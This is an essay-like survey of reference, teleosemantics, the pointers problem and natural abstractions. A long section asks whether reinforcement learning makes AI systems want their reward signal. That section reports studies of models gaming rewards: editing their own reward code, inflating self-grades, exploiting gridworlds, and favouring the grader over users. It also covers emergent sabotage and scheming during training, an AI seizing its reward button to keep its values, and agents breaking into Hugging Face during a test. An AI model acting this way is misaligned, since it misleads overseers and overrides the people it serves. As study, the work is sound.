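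A model's words might refer even if its inner states don't. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that words refer because of their history of use, which a model may inherit from its training text without being able to grasp it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) similarly compares models to a photocopier, whose copy of the name "Shakespeare" still refers to Shakespeare. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, disputes that natural history generally grounds reference, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the concern that such an account makes reference too thin. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model that prints "apricot" may refer to apricots no matter what state A is about, so its vocabulary is poor evidence of what A is about.

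### Reference as an alignment problem

Demski's post *Teleosemantics!* connects alignment to teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain meaning by function. He proposes that a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. On this view, a map is about a territory, and not the reverse, because the mapmaker changes the map to fit the land, even though each carries information about the other.

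By this test, the designers hoped to optimise A to reflect apricots, but the training process optimised it to fit the presses. Demski doesn't discuss that case, but he raises a related worry about AI statements. If an agent chooses every statement for its consequences, none is optimised for accuracy, so on his theory they would lack meaning. He isn't convinced that such agents must behave this way, since accuracy can be a useful subgoal. He thinks we need a better account of this to judge whether an AI is honest. Another post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, drops the need for a selection history. Swampman's thoughts would still have meaning because the best explanation of them is that they aim to match the world, much as a wish to win explains a grandmaster's moves. On this version, the two identical networks would have the same content.

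Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, describes a failed attempt to solve the problem directly. In 2018 he had hoped to find out how reference works and add that ability to Demski's model-utility learner, which learns a model of the world and then a concept from labelled examples. He published one post and abandoned two more in draft. In one draft, he noted that a few gestures could teach an ancient Roman what a word for horses refers to, but that explaining potassium-40 would take much longer, although it is physically simpler. He wanted an AI that could pick out the concepts people find obvious as easily as people do.

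Steiner saw that this wouldn't be enough, because "the things people would give as examples" would still fit best, as with Demski's bridges. He then tried treating the examples as moves in a cooperative game. Somebody who shows the AI real strawberries and no plastic ones is trying to communicate that plastic ones don't count, even if a good plastic one could fool her. To play this game, the AI has to know that the other player is the person, not the whole process that produces the examples. But specifying the person is "itself a reference", so Steiner couldn't use this solution without first solving the problem of reference. He concluded that an AI can't learn to refer as people do without a deep understanding of people.

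### Knowing her wish and serving it

A swindler may know exactly what his victim wants, but his goal is to get her money. An AI could likewise have an accurate inner state about the observer's wish for an apricot and use it to persuade her to accept a plum. Finding such a state in a network would therefore not show that the network's goal is to give the observer what she wants.

Theories tested on frogs can hide this distinction. Artiga writes in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that a main tenet of current teleosemantics is that simple representations both describe and direct. The frog's state would mean both "there is food there" and "snap at it". Artiga argues that this claim, combined with the theory's other principles, would imply that every representation does both. But an agent like Hibbard's keeps its world model separate from the function that scores it, and the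 same model could serve many goals.

David Papineau's theory applies directly to goals, since it holds that a desire's content is the effect for which selection favoured it. A belief's content is what must be true for the resulting action to satisfy the desire. If a desire for food makes somebody go to the fridge, for example, her belief is that there is food in the fridge. An AI's drive to put fruit on the plate causes a series of effects, and training favoured the drive because of the last two, the press and the stored number. Papineau's theory therefore seems to imply that these are the AI's goal, even if its perceptual states are about fruit.

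However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people don't always want what helped their ancestors reproduce. Someone may want sex but not babies, although evolution favoured the desire for sex partly because it led to babies. An AI trained on button presses might similarly want apricots and be indifferent to the button.

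## Whether systems trained on a signal come to want the signal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning usually produces systems that care about something other than their reward. If he is right, an AI that wants apricots and is indifferent to the button would not be unusual. Turner doubts that the usual training methods will produce reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. In the apricot scene, a reward optimiser would choose an empty plate and a stored 1 over an apricot and a stored 0.

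Much of the case against using signals as goals concerns agents that optimise for reward. Influence diagrams show which variables an optimal policy could gain by interfering with, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument is about an agent that plans to get reward. If Turner is right, these results may be correct but describe an agent that designers are unlikely to get. The system would pursue whatever concept it had learned in training.

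### What a reward does to a network

Turner explains that training adjusts a network's weights to make the actions that led to a reward more likely in similar situations. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests pleasure.

Suppose a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. The AI's network is processing the trash, the can and the movement of its arm at the time, so each press strengthens the parts that recognise trash and move it. Later the AI works out that the button changes its weights, and it considers pressing the button itself. Doing so would make it more likely to press again, but nothing in its past has made it care about having its weights changed, so on Turner's account it has no reason to press.

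An AI trained by button presses to pick up trash may have a reason not to start wanting the presses, because it would then leave the trash on the floor. Turner thinks this is why most people don't seek out direct stimulation of their own reward system. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that an AI that doesn't want reward would probably still want control of the button, and could seize it, to stop anybody from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse.

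Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward, but this doesn't contradict Turner, because the proofs don't carry over to real agents. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each state is and passes high values back from rewarding states to the states that lead to them. Turner points out that anyone who learned this way would become an addict. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually reach the person's present location, and she would set out to get it. The proofs assume that the agent tries every action at least once, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. If the AI never presses the button in training, training never strengthens its tendency to press it. Turner would keep the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do.

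He limits the claim in several ways. He expects capable agents to have some weaker values about reward alongside their main ones. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which involve no planning. He also allows that training on very varied tasks could favour thoughts about reward, since these, unlike thoughts about mazes, would help with both mazes and sonnets.

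The 2022 essay did not analyse language models that begin reinforcement learning after reading vast amounts of text. This omission now matters because a language model has read about rewards, graders and AIs that cheat, so it may think about reward from the start, as the trash robot never did. Training will strengthen such thoughts if they come before a success. Turner later cited this as a reason to think reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, but he still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce it spontaneously.

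### Whether selection favours reward-seekers

Critics answer that training selects for reward, whatever the mechanism. An AI that tries to get the button pressed gets at least as much reward as one that tries to find apricots, and it gets more whenever finding apricots isn't the best way to get the button pressed.

Turner replies that the same argument would wrongly imply that people's overriding aim is to pass on their genes, since evolution selected for that. Selection for reward is also selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

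This reply depends on the word "always". Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 episodes no real apricot is within reach, but the observer would accept a wax one. An AI that wants apricots gets 980 presses, while one that wants presses gets 1,000. As with the mistaken labels, a regular error by the observer favours the concept nearer the button. But the advantage is small, and the AI could gain it without a new goal, by still wanting apricots and learning a separate rule to serve wax ones when no real ones are within reach.

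Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers three kinds of motivation that could earn an AI equal reward in training: a single goal of getting reward, a patchwork of narrow motives, and scheming, in which the AI wants something else in the long run and plays along during training to get it. All three produce roughly the same behaviour there, so selecting on behaviour can't separate them. The essay suggests that simplicity might favour the single goal, since it applies to every task and every task reinforces it. A schemer also needs an extra step of reasoning ("seek reward only while it serves my plan") that training never exercises, so the step may be lost. This account of how networks learn is plausible, but the essay calls the outcome far from certain.

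Even if selection does favour something near the end of the causal chain, the stored number is not the last link. Software uses the number to calculate a change in the weights, and the company then deploys a model with the changed weights. Redwood Research points out that an AI might want high reward in the current episode, strong reinforcement of its current action, or simply to be the version that people go on using. These can conflict. Reinforcement of an action at time t often depends on the return,

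G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where γ is a discount on later rewards. If γ is 0.9, an action that brings a reward of 1 now has a higher return than one that brings 1.05 a step later, although the second gives the episode a higher total. An AI that wants to remain in use might give up both rewards if taking them would reveal its motives. So a system could fail Turner's test for a reward optimiser and still have a goal about the training process.

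### Two networks and a slot machine

A reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a 2024 online discussion, argues that Turner's claim fails even for the methods he restricts it to. Its hypothetical example is two networks trained to choose between two levers, only one of which usually gives a reward.

The first network has no input. It learns to pull the left lever because that lever gives a reward. If somebody swaps the levers after training, the network keeps pulling the left one and gets no reward, because it learned an action and reward is not its target.

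The second network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and goes through many swaps in training. After training, with its weights frozen, it pulls the wrong lever a few times following a swap and then changes over. In effect, it has learned to estimate the chance that a swap has happened. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the network's initial estimate of the chance of a swap is 1 per cent. A failure is four times as likely after a swap as without one, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The odds start at 1 to 99, reach 64 to 99 after three failures and 256 to 99 after four, and the network switches at the fourth.

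The same algorithm, which does not represent an environment or a goal, therefore produced one network that repeats a habit and another that pursues reward. This is a good objection to claims about everything policy-gradient methods can produce. It is weaker evidence about Turner's test, because the slot machine has no task apart from the payout, so the network never had to choose between a payout and something the payout stood for. The network also received its rewards as input, which the apricot AI would not if the stored number went only to the training software.

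### Cheating that spreads

When a trained system earns reward without doing the job, there are at least three explanations. It may have a goal about the signal and choose actions it expects to raise that signal. It may be repeating a habit that was rewarded in training. Or the designers may have misspecified the task, so the system is doing what they rewarded or told it to do, like the boat that circled for points. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and most published experiments support one of them better than the others.

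The best-known early experiment is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained language models on a series of tasks that offered progressively more serious ways to cheat, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear. They then tested the models on a task that was not in the training, where the models could edit the code that calculated their own reward. The models rewrote the code in well under 1 per cent of trials.

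A narrow habit can't explain the edits to the reward code, because flattering a user and editing a file are very different actions. But a system whose main goal was a high score would have edited the code almost every time. The result looks more like a general readiness to cheat that occasionally extended to editing that code. The researchers also designed the tasks to be easy to cheat on, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary training.

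Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) used coding tasks from the company's real training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on such tasks. It learned to use them, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding scores, for instance by cooperating with malicious requests and attempting sabotage. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

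The cheating earned reward in both versions, so reward alone can't explain the difference. The model seems to have learned different things about itself depending on what the cheating meant in context. This fits Turner's picture, in which reward strengthens whatever is happening in the network at the time. The researchers chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable and supplied the methods for cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen unprompted.

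### Models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models direct control over their reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

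- In the control condition, the reward was an external measure of accuracy.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward ignored the grade.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries but by only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Some of the gap on summaries was overconfidence, because the honest condition also had a gap of about 0.55. Africa and Ting can attribute the remaining 0.37 or so to the grade's control over the reward.

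The paper calls the behaviour wireheading, and the inflated grade does replace the measurement the reward was meant to carry. But the experiment doesn't show that the models wanted reward. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompt, so the prompt didn't reveal whether the grade affected the reward. Training made high grades more frequent because high rewards followed them. This would happen even if the model didn't know what its grade was for, so a learned habit is enough to explain the result. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, even though only the grades earned reward, so learning to inflate grades need not displace the task.

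A follow-up could test this directly by freezing the trained model, explaining to it that a low grade now brings the high reward, and asking it for more summaries. A model with the habit would keep giving itself high grades, while one that wanted reward would give itself low ones.

Both models are small, and writing a high number is about the simplest form of tampering. Africa and Ting warn that a more aware model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, if it expected the grades to influence whether people deploy it.

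### Gridworlds in words

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turns a set of small safety tests into text games for language models. In some of these games, the score the agent observes differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The prompt included the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves, but not the goal. The table gives average scores for some of the models, none of which were trained on these games.

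| Test | Model | Observed score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

In the first two rows, the observed score is far above the hidden one, which looks like reward-seeking. But in Absent Supervisor, a forbidden shortcut lowers the observed score only when a supervisor is present. An agent that wanted the observed score would take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away, but all four models took it whether or not the supervisor was there.

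Similarly, in Boat Race, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow tile, which earned points each time, and never went around the track. Its reasoning showed that it had noticed the repetition, but it carried on. Unlike the boat's loop in Coast Runners, this loop was a poor way to get points. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and ended with more than twice GPT-5-mini's observed score. GPT-5-mini's loop is therefore better described as a bad local strategy than as a sign that it wanted the signal.

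Good scores can also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on Safe Interruptibility, which tests whether an agent lets people shut it down, but it had mistaken the tile marked "I" for something to collect. It walked into the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it must have picked the object up.

To check how much of the failure came from not knowing the task, Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that the aim in Boat Race was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so much of its failure came from a misspecified task. The rest may come from a lack of skill, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without any instructions. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the prompt is not the main cause of the gap, but that doesn't show that the gap comes from what the model wants.

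They then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed score. Training raised that score but didn't improve the hidden one, and sometimes lowered it. The models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that scored well, and they settled on it before they came across the safe strategy. Changes to the prompts, to the way the algorithm assigned credit and to the amount of random exploration didn't fix this. This is how habits form on Turner's account, but that account isn't necessarily reassuring, because a habit can keep producing the wrong result as reliably as a goal can.

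### An agent that can satisfy itself

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a reward modelled on hunger. The agents were small networks, not language models. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It also has three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening things. Each need h starts at 0.5, grows slowly and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's total drive is

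D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and at each step it receives a reward equal to the fall in D. Over a whole episode these rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so the agent can never collect more than the starting drive, 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Some researchers had hoped that a limit like this would make a signal safe, because cheating could bring only so much.

Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it in the first step earns the full 0.75. The agent can then fetch the key and reach the goal, which earns almost 1 more if it takes about 17 steps. So an agent that wanted as much reward as possible would use the reset once or twice and then do the task.

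The trained agents didn't do that. They learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs when the reset action was available and in 71 of 80 when it wasn't. In a second environment, they learned it in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. The agents earned about 0.7 in discounted reward per episode, less than half of what the best strategies earned. They didn't press the reset compulsively either. Their choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four main settings they pressed the reset less often than they would have by choosing at random. Metoyer's summary is that the learning algorithm failed to learn the task.

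This result tells against reading every wireheading experiment as evidence of a goal. The agent tampered with its reward channel and neglected its task, which is what theorists of tampering predict, but it wasn't pursuing the signal well either. With the needs always low, there was little left in the signal to guide it towards the key and the door. A price on each press changed the outcome:

| Cost per press | Runs that learned the task | Median share of steps spent pressing |
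|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 | – |

Metoyer registered predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed, including the one that agents would keep tampering at a cost of 0.1. After the experiments, Metoyer calculated that the best strategy still solves the task. That calculation covers 200 sampled layouts in each environment with the whole grid visible, but the agents saw only part of the grid. The result may not carry over to language models, which don't start out choosing at random.

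### Beliefs about the grader

In the experiments on self-grading and gridworlds, a habit and a goal would mostly have produced the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tries to distinguish them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers trained a model further on made-up documents that described the grader as rewarding things that conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They then measured how often the model did what each party preferred.

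They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. On coding and alignment tasks, these versions often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, and did so more often as training went on. The researchers also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The average shift in behaviour towards the grader's preference was 33 per cent for the ordinary model and 86 per cent for a version trained to exploit its rewards.

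A fixed habit can't explain this result, because a habit wouldn't change when only the model's beliefs about the grader changed. A misspecified task doesn't easily explain it either, provided the model understood that users or developers wanted something else. Of the experiments described here, this one gives the best evidence that reinforcement learning can shift a language model's goal towards satisfying the evaluator. It is also the result that fits Turner's 2022 essay least well.

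It still falls short of a reward optimiser. The model followed what it took to be the grader's preference, and the grader's judgement comes earlier in the chain than the stored number. A model could serve that judgement faithfully without ever tampering with the reward code. The o3 versions had no safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves, and the 86 per cent figure comes from a model deliberately trained to exploit rewards.

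In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked. That is an interest in the reward channel, but it could come from wanting the score or from wanting to find out what the task requires.

A model's written reasoning might help to decide such cases. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what rewarding misbehaviour does to models trained to have a particular character, the user claims to be one of the assistant's graders. A second model then reads the assistant's private reasoning and records separately whether the assistant mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader or the scoring as a reason to answer, and whether it suspects a test. This separation is useful because a model can know that somebody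 is grading it and ignore the fact. But a stated reason is still ambiguous, since a model that writes "this will get a high reward" may only mean that the answer is good.

### Telling a goal from a habit

A better test would offer a trained system choices it never faced in training. In the apricot scene, the designers could freeze the AI's weights, put it in a new room, make sure it understood the situation, and then run three trials. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

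| Trial | Goal about the signal | Learned habit | Misspecified task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observer will now press for plums, though she has said that she wants apricots | Serves plums | Serves what it served in training | Serves apricots, since she has asked for them |
| One lever stores a 1 and leaves the plate empty, and another delivers an apricot and stores a 0 | Pulls the first lever | Pulls whichever lever looks more like something from training | Pulls the second lever, once it knows that only the fruit counts |
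| The designers explain exactly what counts as success, but the old shortcut still earns presses | Keeps taking the shortcut | Keeps taking the shortcut | Stops taking the shortcut |

No single trial can separate all three explanations. The first can reveal a goal about the signal, but it can't distinguish a habit from a misspecified task, because both lead to apricots. The second can mislead if the lever that stores a 1 looks like the old button. The third can identify a misspecified task but can't distinguish a goal from a habit. Together, the first and third separate all three explanations, if the AI believes what it hears. The AI should also have gone through ordinary training, because if designers had told it to maximise reward, or shown it examples of doing so, the trials would only show that it had learned to do what they taught it.

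Further trials could show which late link the AI cares about. If an AI learns that its weights will never change again, it still has a reason to pull the lever if it wants the stored number, but not if it wants reinforcement. An AI that wants to stay in use would probably choose the apricot, because it would expect the designers to replace a model that chose the number, so it would pass the test, as would a schemer.

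Redwood Research describes a larger version called the honest test. Developers give an AI real control over its own weights and training in an isolated container, tell it truthfully what they are doing, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about reward in the current episode should do so even if it expects the developers to retire it afterwards. It is hard to convince the AI that the offer is real, since it may suspect that the developers will interrupt and train against whatever it does.

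If developers train against the test's result, the test stops working. A reward-seeking AI may learn only to disbelieve honest tests. Training may also remove the AIs that take the reward while developers are watching and leave the ones that wait.

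## Whether there is a definite human state to aim at

Suppose designers could train an AI to want whatever they chose, and to keep wanting it even with the reward button within reach. If they chose the most distal target, a person's own wishes, those wishes might not be definite enough for the AI to aim at. What a person values depends on concepts in her picture of the world, which the AI's picture may lack. Her values also change, partly because of the AI.

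### Values that refer to a model

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls the mismatch between concepts the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he observes that people care about things like trees, cars and other people, which are latent variables in their models of the world, rather than about their own sense data or the exact arrangement of matter. People had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and Wentworth cares about the happiness of people he will never meet, though he will never see or hear whether they are happy. People want the things they care about to be well in reality, whatever they believe about them.

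The thing a person values may not exist. Wentworth's example is somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, an AI trying to serve her wish has nothing to make happy.

An AI could simply ignore ghosts that a person wrongly believes in, but Demski makes the case harder in a follow-up also titled *The Pointers Problem*. He imagines a community where nearly everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and where people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by what the ghosts want. A member who learned that there were no ghosts could keep all her other values. She could drop every value she had justified by ghosts, which would leave her with pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she could try to work out which of her values she would have come to hold anyway. If her beliefs already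 settle which of these she would do, the AI can infer it and help her. In Demski's difficult case, she wouldn't trust her own reaction and would want to think for a long time first, so her present state doesn't contain the answer.

One reader objected that most of a person's motives don't involve ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in them would still protect her family. That seems right, but it would be less reassuring if the missing concept were "person" or "happy".

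According to Wentworth, an AI that plans with the person's model of the world will make her mistakes, but if it plans with its own, the variables that her values refer to may not exist in it. He doesn't think the problem arises for every concept, since even an alien could notice that trees are a repeating pattern and that examining one tree tells you something about the others.

### What a person can examine

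The AI could try to avoid relying on a person's concepts by asking the person for a verdict. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows somebody pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. He would much prefer a world without it, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world about equal to one with no genocide. If a few pictures do show mass graves, probably in news broadcasts, he ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that he wants genocides kept out of the news.

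Asking him to rank the AI's possible actions doesn't solve this. He would need a model accurate enough to predict everything each action leads to. The actions would also have to make sense in his model, and genetic engineering, for example, would not have made sense to a premodern thinker.

A search for options that look good makes the errors matter more. Demski refers to the results as siren worlds. Suppose the plans an AI could offer vary in their true value, and the person's impression of a plan is its true value plus an independent error from everything she didn't see. If both follow a normal distribution around 0, a plan that looks x better than average is really worth, on average,

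x × σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

where σ_v is the spread of the true values and σ_e the spread of the errors. If the spreads are equal, the plan is worth half of what it appears to be. If the errors spread three times as widely, it is worth a tenth. This is a mild case, because it assumes that the errors have nothing to do with the plan's value. In the genocide example they do, since hiding the killing is exactly what makes the world look better.

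People may also have no verdict on a whole outcome for the AI to discover. A reader of Demski's post pointed out that somebody choosing between two options only has to compare them where they differ. If her values are a sum over a million things and a decision affects only the third, she only needs to think about the third. So she can act on her values all her life without ever evaluating them in full. Helping her judge better then means helping her compare options that differ in more complicated ways, rather than measuring more precisely a total she already has.

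### Curing depression by two methods

Demski uses depression to compare two ways an AI could serve someone whose concepts it lacks. Many psychologists think depression is a network of phenomena that reinforce one another, as when poor sleep lowers a person's mood and low mood keeps her awake. People usually talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes the symptoms. Suppose people want to get rid of depression but can't understand the network, while the AI understands the network in detail but has no variable for depression.

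One remedy, which Demski attributes to Wentworth, is translation. The AI looks for the function of its own variables that best matches the person's concept, and aims for that. Here the function might be "at least three of these five symptoms".

Demski's own remedy starts from the person who wants help. In that person's model, depression is real, so she can judge the AI's estimates by whether they track the true condition, as she understands it. Matching her own estimate would be a bad target, because the AI could do that by fooling her. She can also come to trust the AI's estimate more than her own, as she might trust a psychiatrist whose theory of depression had won a Nobel prize and led to better treatments.

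A person's trust in an AI's estimate should depend on how she thinks the AI arrived at it. If it reports that her brother isn't depressed, she has good reason to believe it when she thinks it usually gets such cases right, but not when she thinks its designers trained it to reassure her.

| What happens | With translation | With Demski's test |
|---|---|---|
| Pills remove one of the brother's three symptoms, and he is as miserable as before | He counts as cured | He doesn't count as cured, if she would reject a count of symptoms as a guide to depression |
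| The AI persuades her that he is well | He doesn't count as cured | He doesn't count as cured |
| No function of the AI's variables matches her concept well | The AI serves the best match it has | The AI has no estimate that qualifies |
| The AI finds a better theory of depression | The AI keeps matching her old concept | The AI can use the new theory, if she would accept it as more accurate |

Demski wants an AI that fails gracefully when there is no good translation, which is a reason not to simply use the best one available. A weakness of his test is that the truth it refers to depends partly on her standards, because depression as she conceives it may not exist. He accepts this, and says it is up to people to decide what would make one model of such a thing more accurate than another. An AI that won her trust by deception wouldn't pass the test, but in practice designers who trained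 it on her reports of trust would reward it anyway.

### The case for natural concepts

The pointers problem would be much easier if other minds tended to arrive at people's concepts on their own, as Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. An overview, *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into the claims that only a small amount of the information in a physical system matters far away from it, that people's everyday concepts summarize that information, and that a wide variety of minds would converge on the same summaries.

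In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result about when one agent's concept must be expressible in another's terms. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. A variable satisfies mediation if, once you know it, learning about one part gives you no further information about the other. It satisfies redundancy if you can work it out from either part alone. Any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. A variable that satisfies both is a natural latent, and Wentworth and Lorell show that an agent whose variable satisfies mediation can guarantee that it is translatable only if it also satisfies redundancy.

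You can tell from either half of an apricot that the fruit is an apricot. So whatever an AI uses to explain what the halves have in common must also determine whether the fruit is an apricot.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. The second batch almost always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving about 0.058 bits of uncertainty. By the theorem, somebody who thinks only in terms of the coin's bias can recover Carol's result with at most twice that uncertainty, about 0.12 bits.

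Depression does worse by this measure. If half of the people who sleep badly are depressed, knowing only that someone sleeps badly leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether they are depressed. Doubling that gives 2 bits, but a yes-or-no question never has more than 1 bit of uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Wentworth and Lorell note that grouping observations usually gives much better bounds. Two half-year records of a person's sleep, mood, appetite and work would each reveal a long-lasting depression fairly well. The concept might therefore be translatable for chronic cases but not for borderline ones.

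They acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes the research for having too few worked examples and for tying the mathematics only loosely to real concepts.

### Evidence from trained models

Wentworth and Lorell argue that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the possible meanings beforehand. Neural networks contain structures that people can interpret, and researchers can often merge parts of different networks. They also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that networks become more alike as they grow, whatever data they train on.

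This last piece of evidence is now disputed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two common practices make large networks look more alike than they are. Some measures of similarity rise with a network's width even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every pair of layers and report the best match, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that the items no longer corresponded, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared, but different networks still tended to place the same items near each other. With 1,001 items and ten neighbours for each, two networks would share only 1 per cent of neighbours by chance.

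In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove the trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* warns that even if networks converge, that alone doesn't settle what their states represent.

All of this compares networks with each other, but the pointers problem concerns networks and people. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested which colours models and people associate with words. For foods, animals and plants, the best models often matched people as well as people matched each other. Agreement fell sharply for words such as "danger" and "hope". *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared the responses of 21 language models to abstract words with those of people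 in earlier experiments.

| Task | Best model's correlation with people | People's correlation with each other |
|---|---|---|
| List what comes to mind for 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | about 0.97 |
| The same for 236 abstract words, half of them about emotions | 0.33 | about 0.91 |
| Rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as emotion and morality | 0.76 | about 0.89 |

In the first task, the models relied too much on word associations and mentioned feelings too rarely. They resembled each other much more than they resembled people. Larger models did no better on this task, but they came closer to people in the rating task. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models can recover the dimensions that matter to people when asked about them, but don't use them as people do in free responses. An AI might therefore answer questions about justice well but use a different concept when it plans.

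Moral concepts show a similar gap. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compared people's judgments of how typical an action was of its moral category with how close the model's representation of the action was to the centre of that category. The highest correlations were below 0.55 in every model and category.

So the evidence is fairly good for apricots and poor for most of what people would want a very capable AI to care about. Better training might bring models closer to people, so this doesn't prove that "good" is an unnatural concept. But *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, gives a reason not to rely on agreement even where researchers find it. It compares learned concepts to the shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. In its main example, image classifiers agree with people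 about ordinary pictures, but noise that people barely notice can make a classifier label a picture of an apple as a toaster. Whether the classifiers' concepts were human-like depended on a detail of the design. When researchers required classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, an attack had to make changes that people also understood, such as turning a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline.

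This matters for choosing a target because an AI optimizes hard for whatever it pursues. Two concepts of goodness could agree in every case anyone had checked, yet disagree about the cases a capable AI found when it looked for the best way to satisfy one of them. A reader who works on natural abstractions replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and use few resources, are nearly universal, but still guessed that "good" as people know it is not a natural abstraction.

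*An Ontology of Representations* objects that current models converge on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories record it, rather than on reality itself. This may be an advantage for now in an AI meant to serve people, because it needs their concepts more than the true ones. It would no longer be an advantage if the AI's own science moved beyond theirs.

### Wants that the AI can change

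Even an AI that shared all of a person's concepts would have to decide which version of her to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food.

Their formal model extends the Markov decision process. Besides the state of the world, s, it includes the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The AI's action a can change both, according to

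T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

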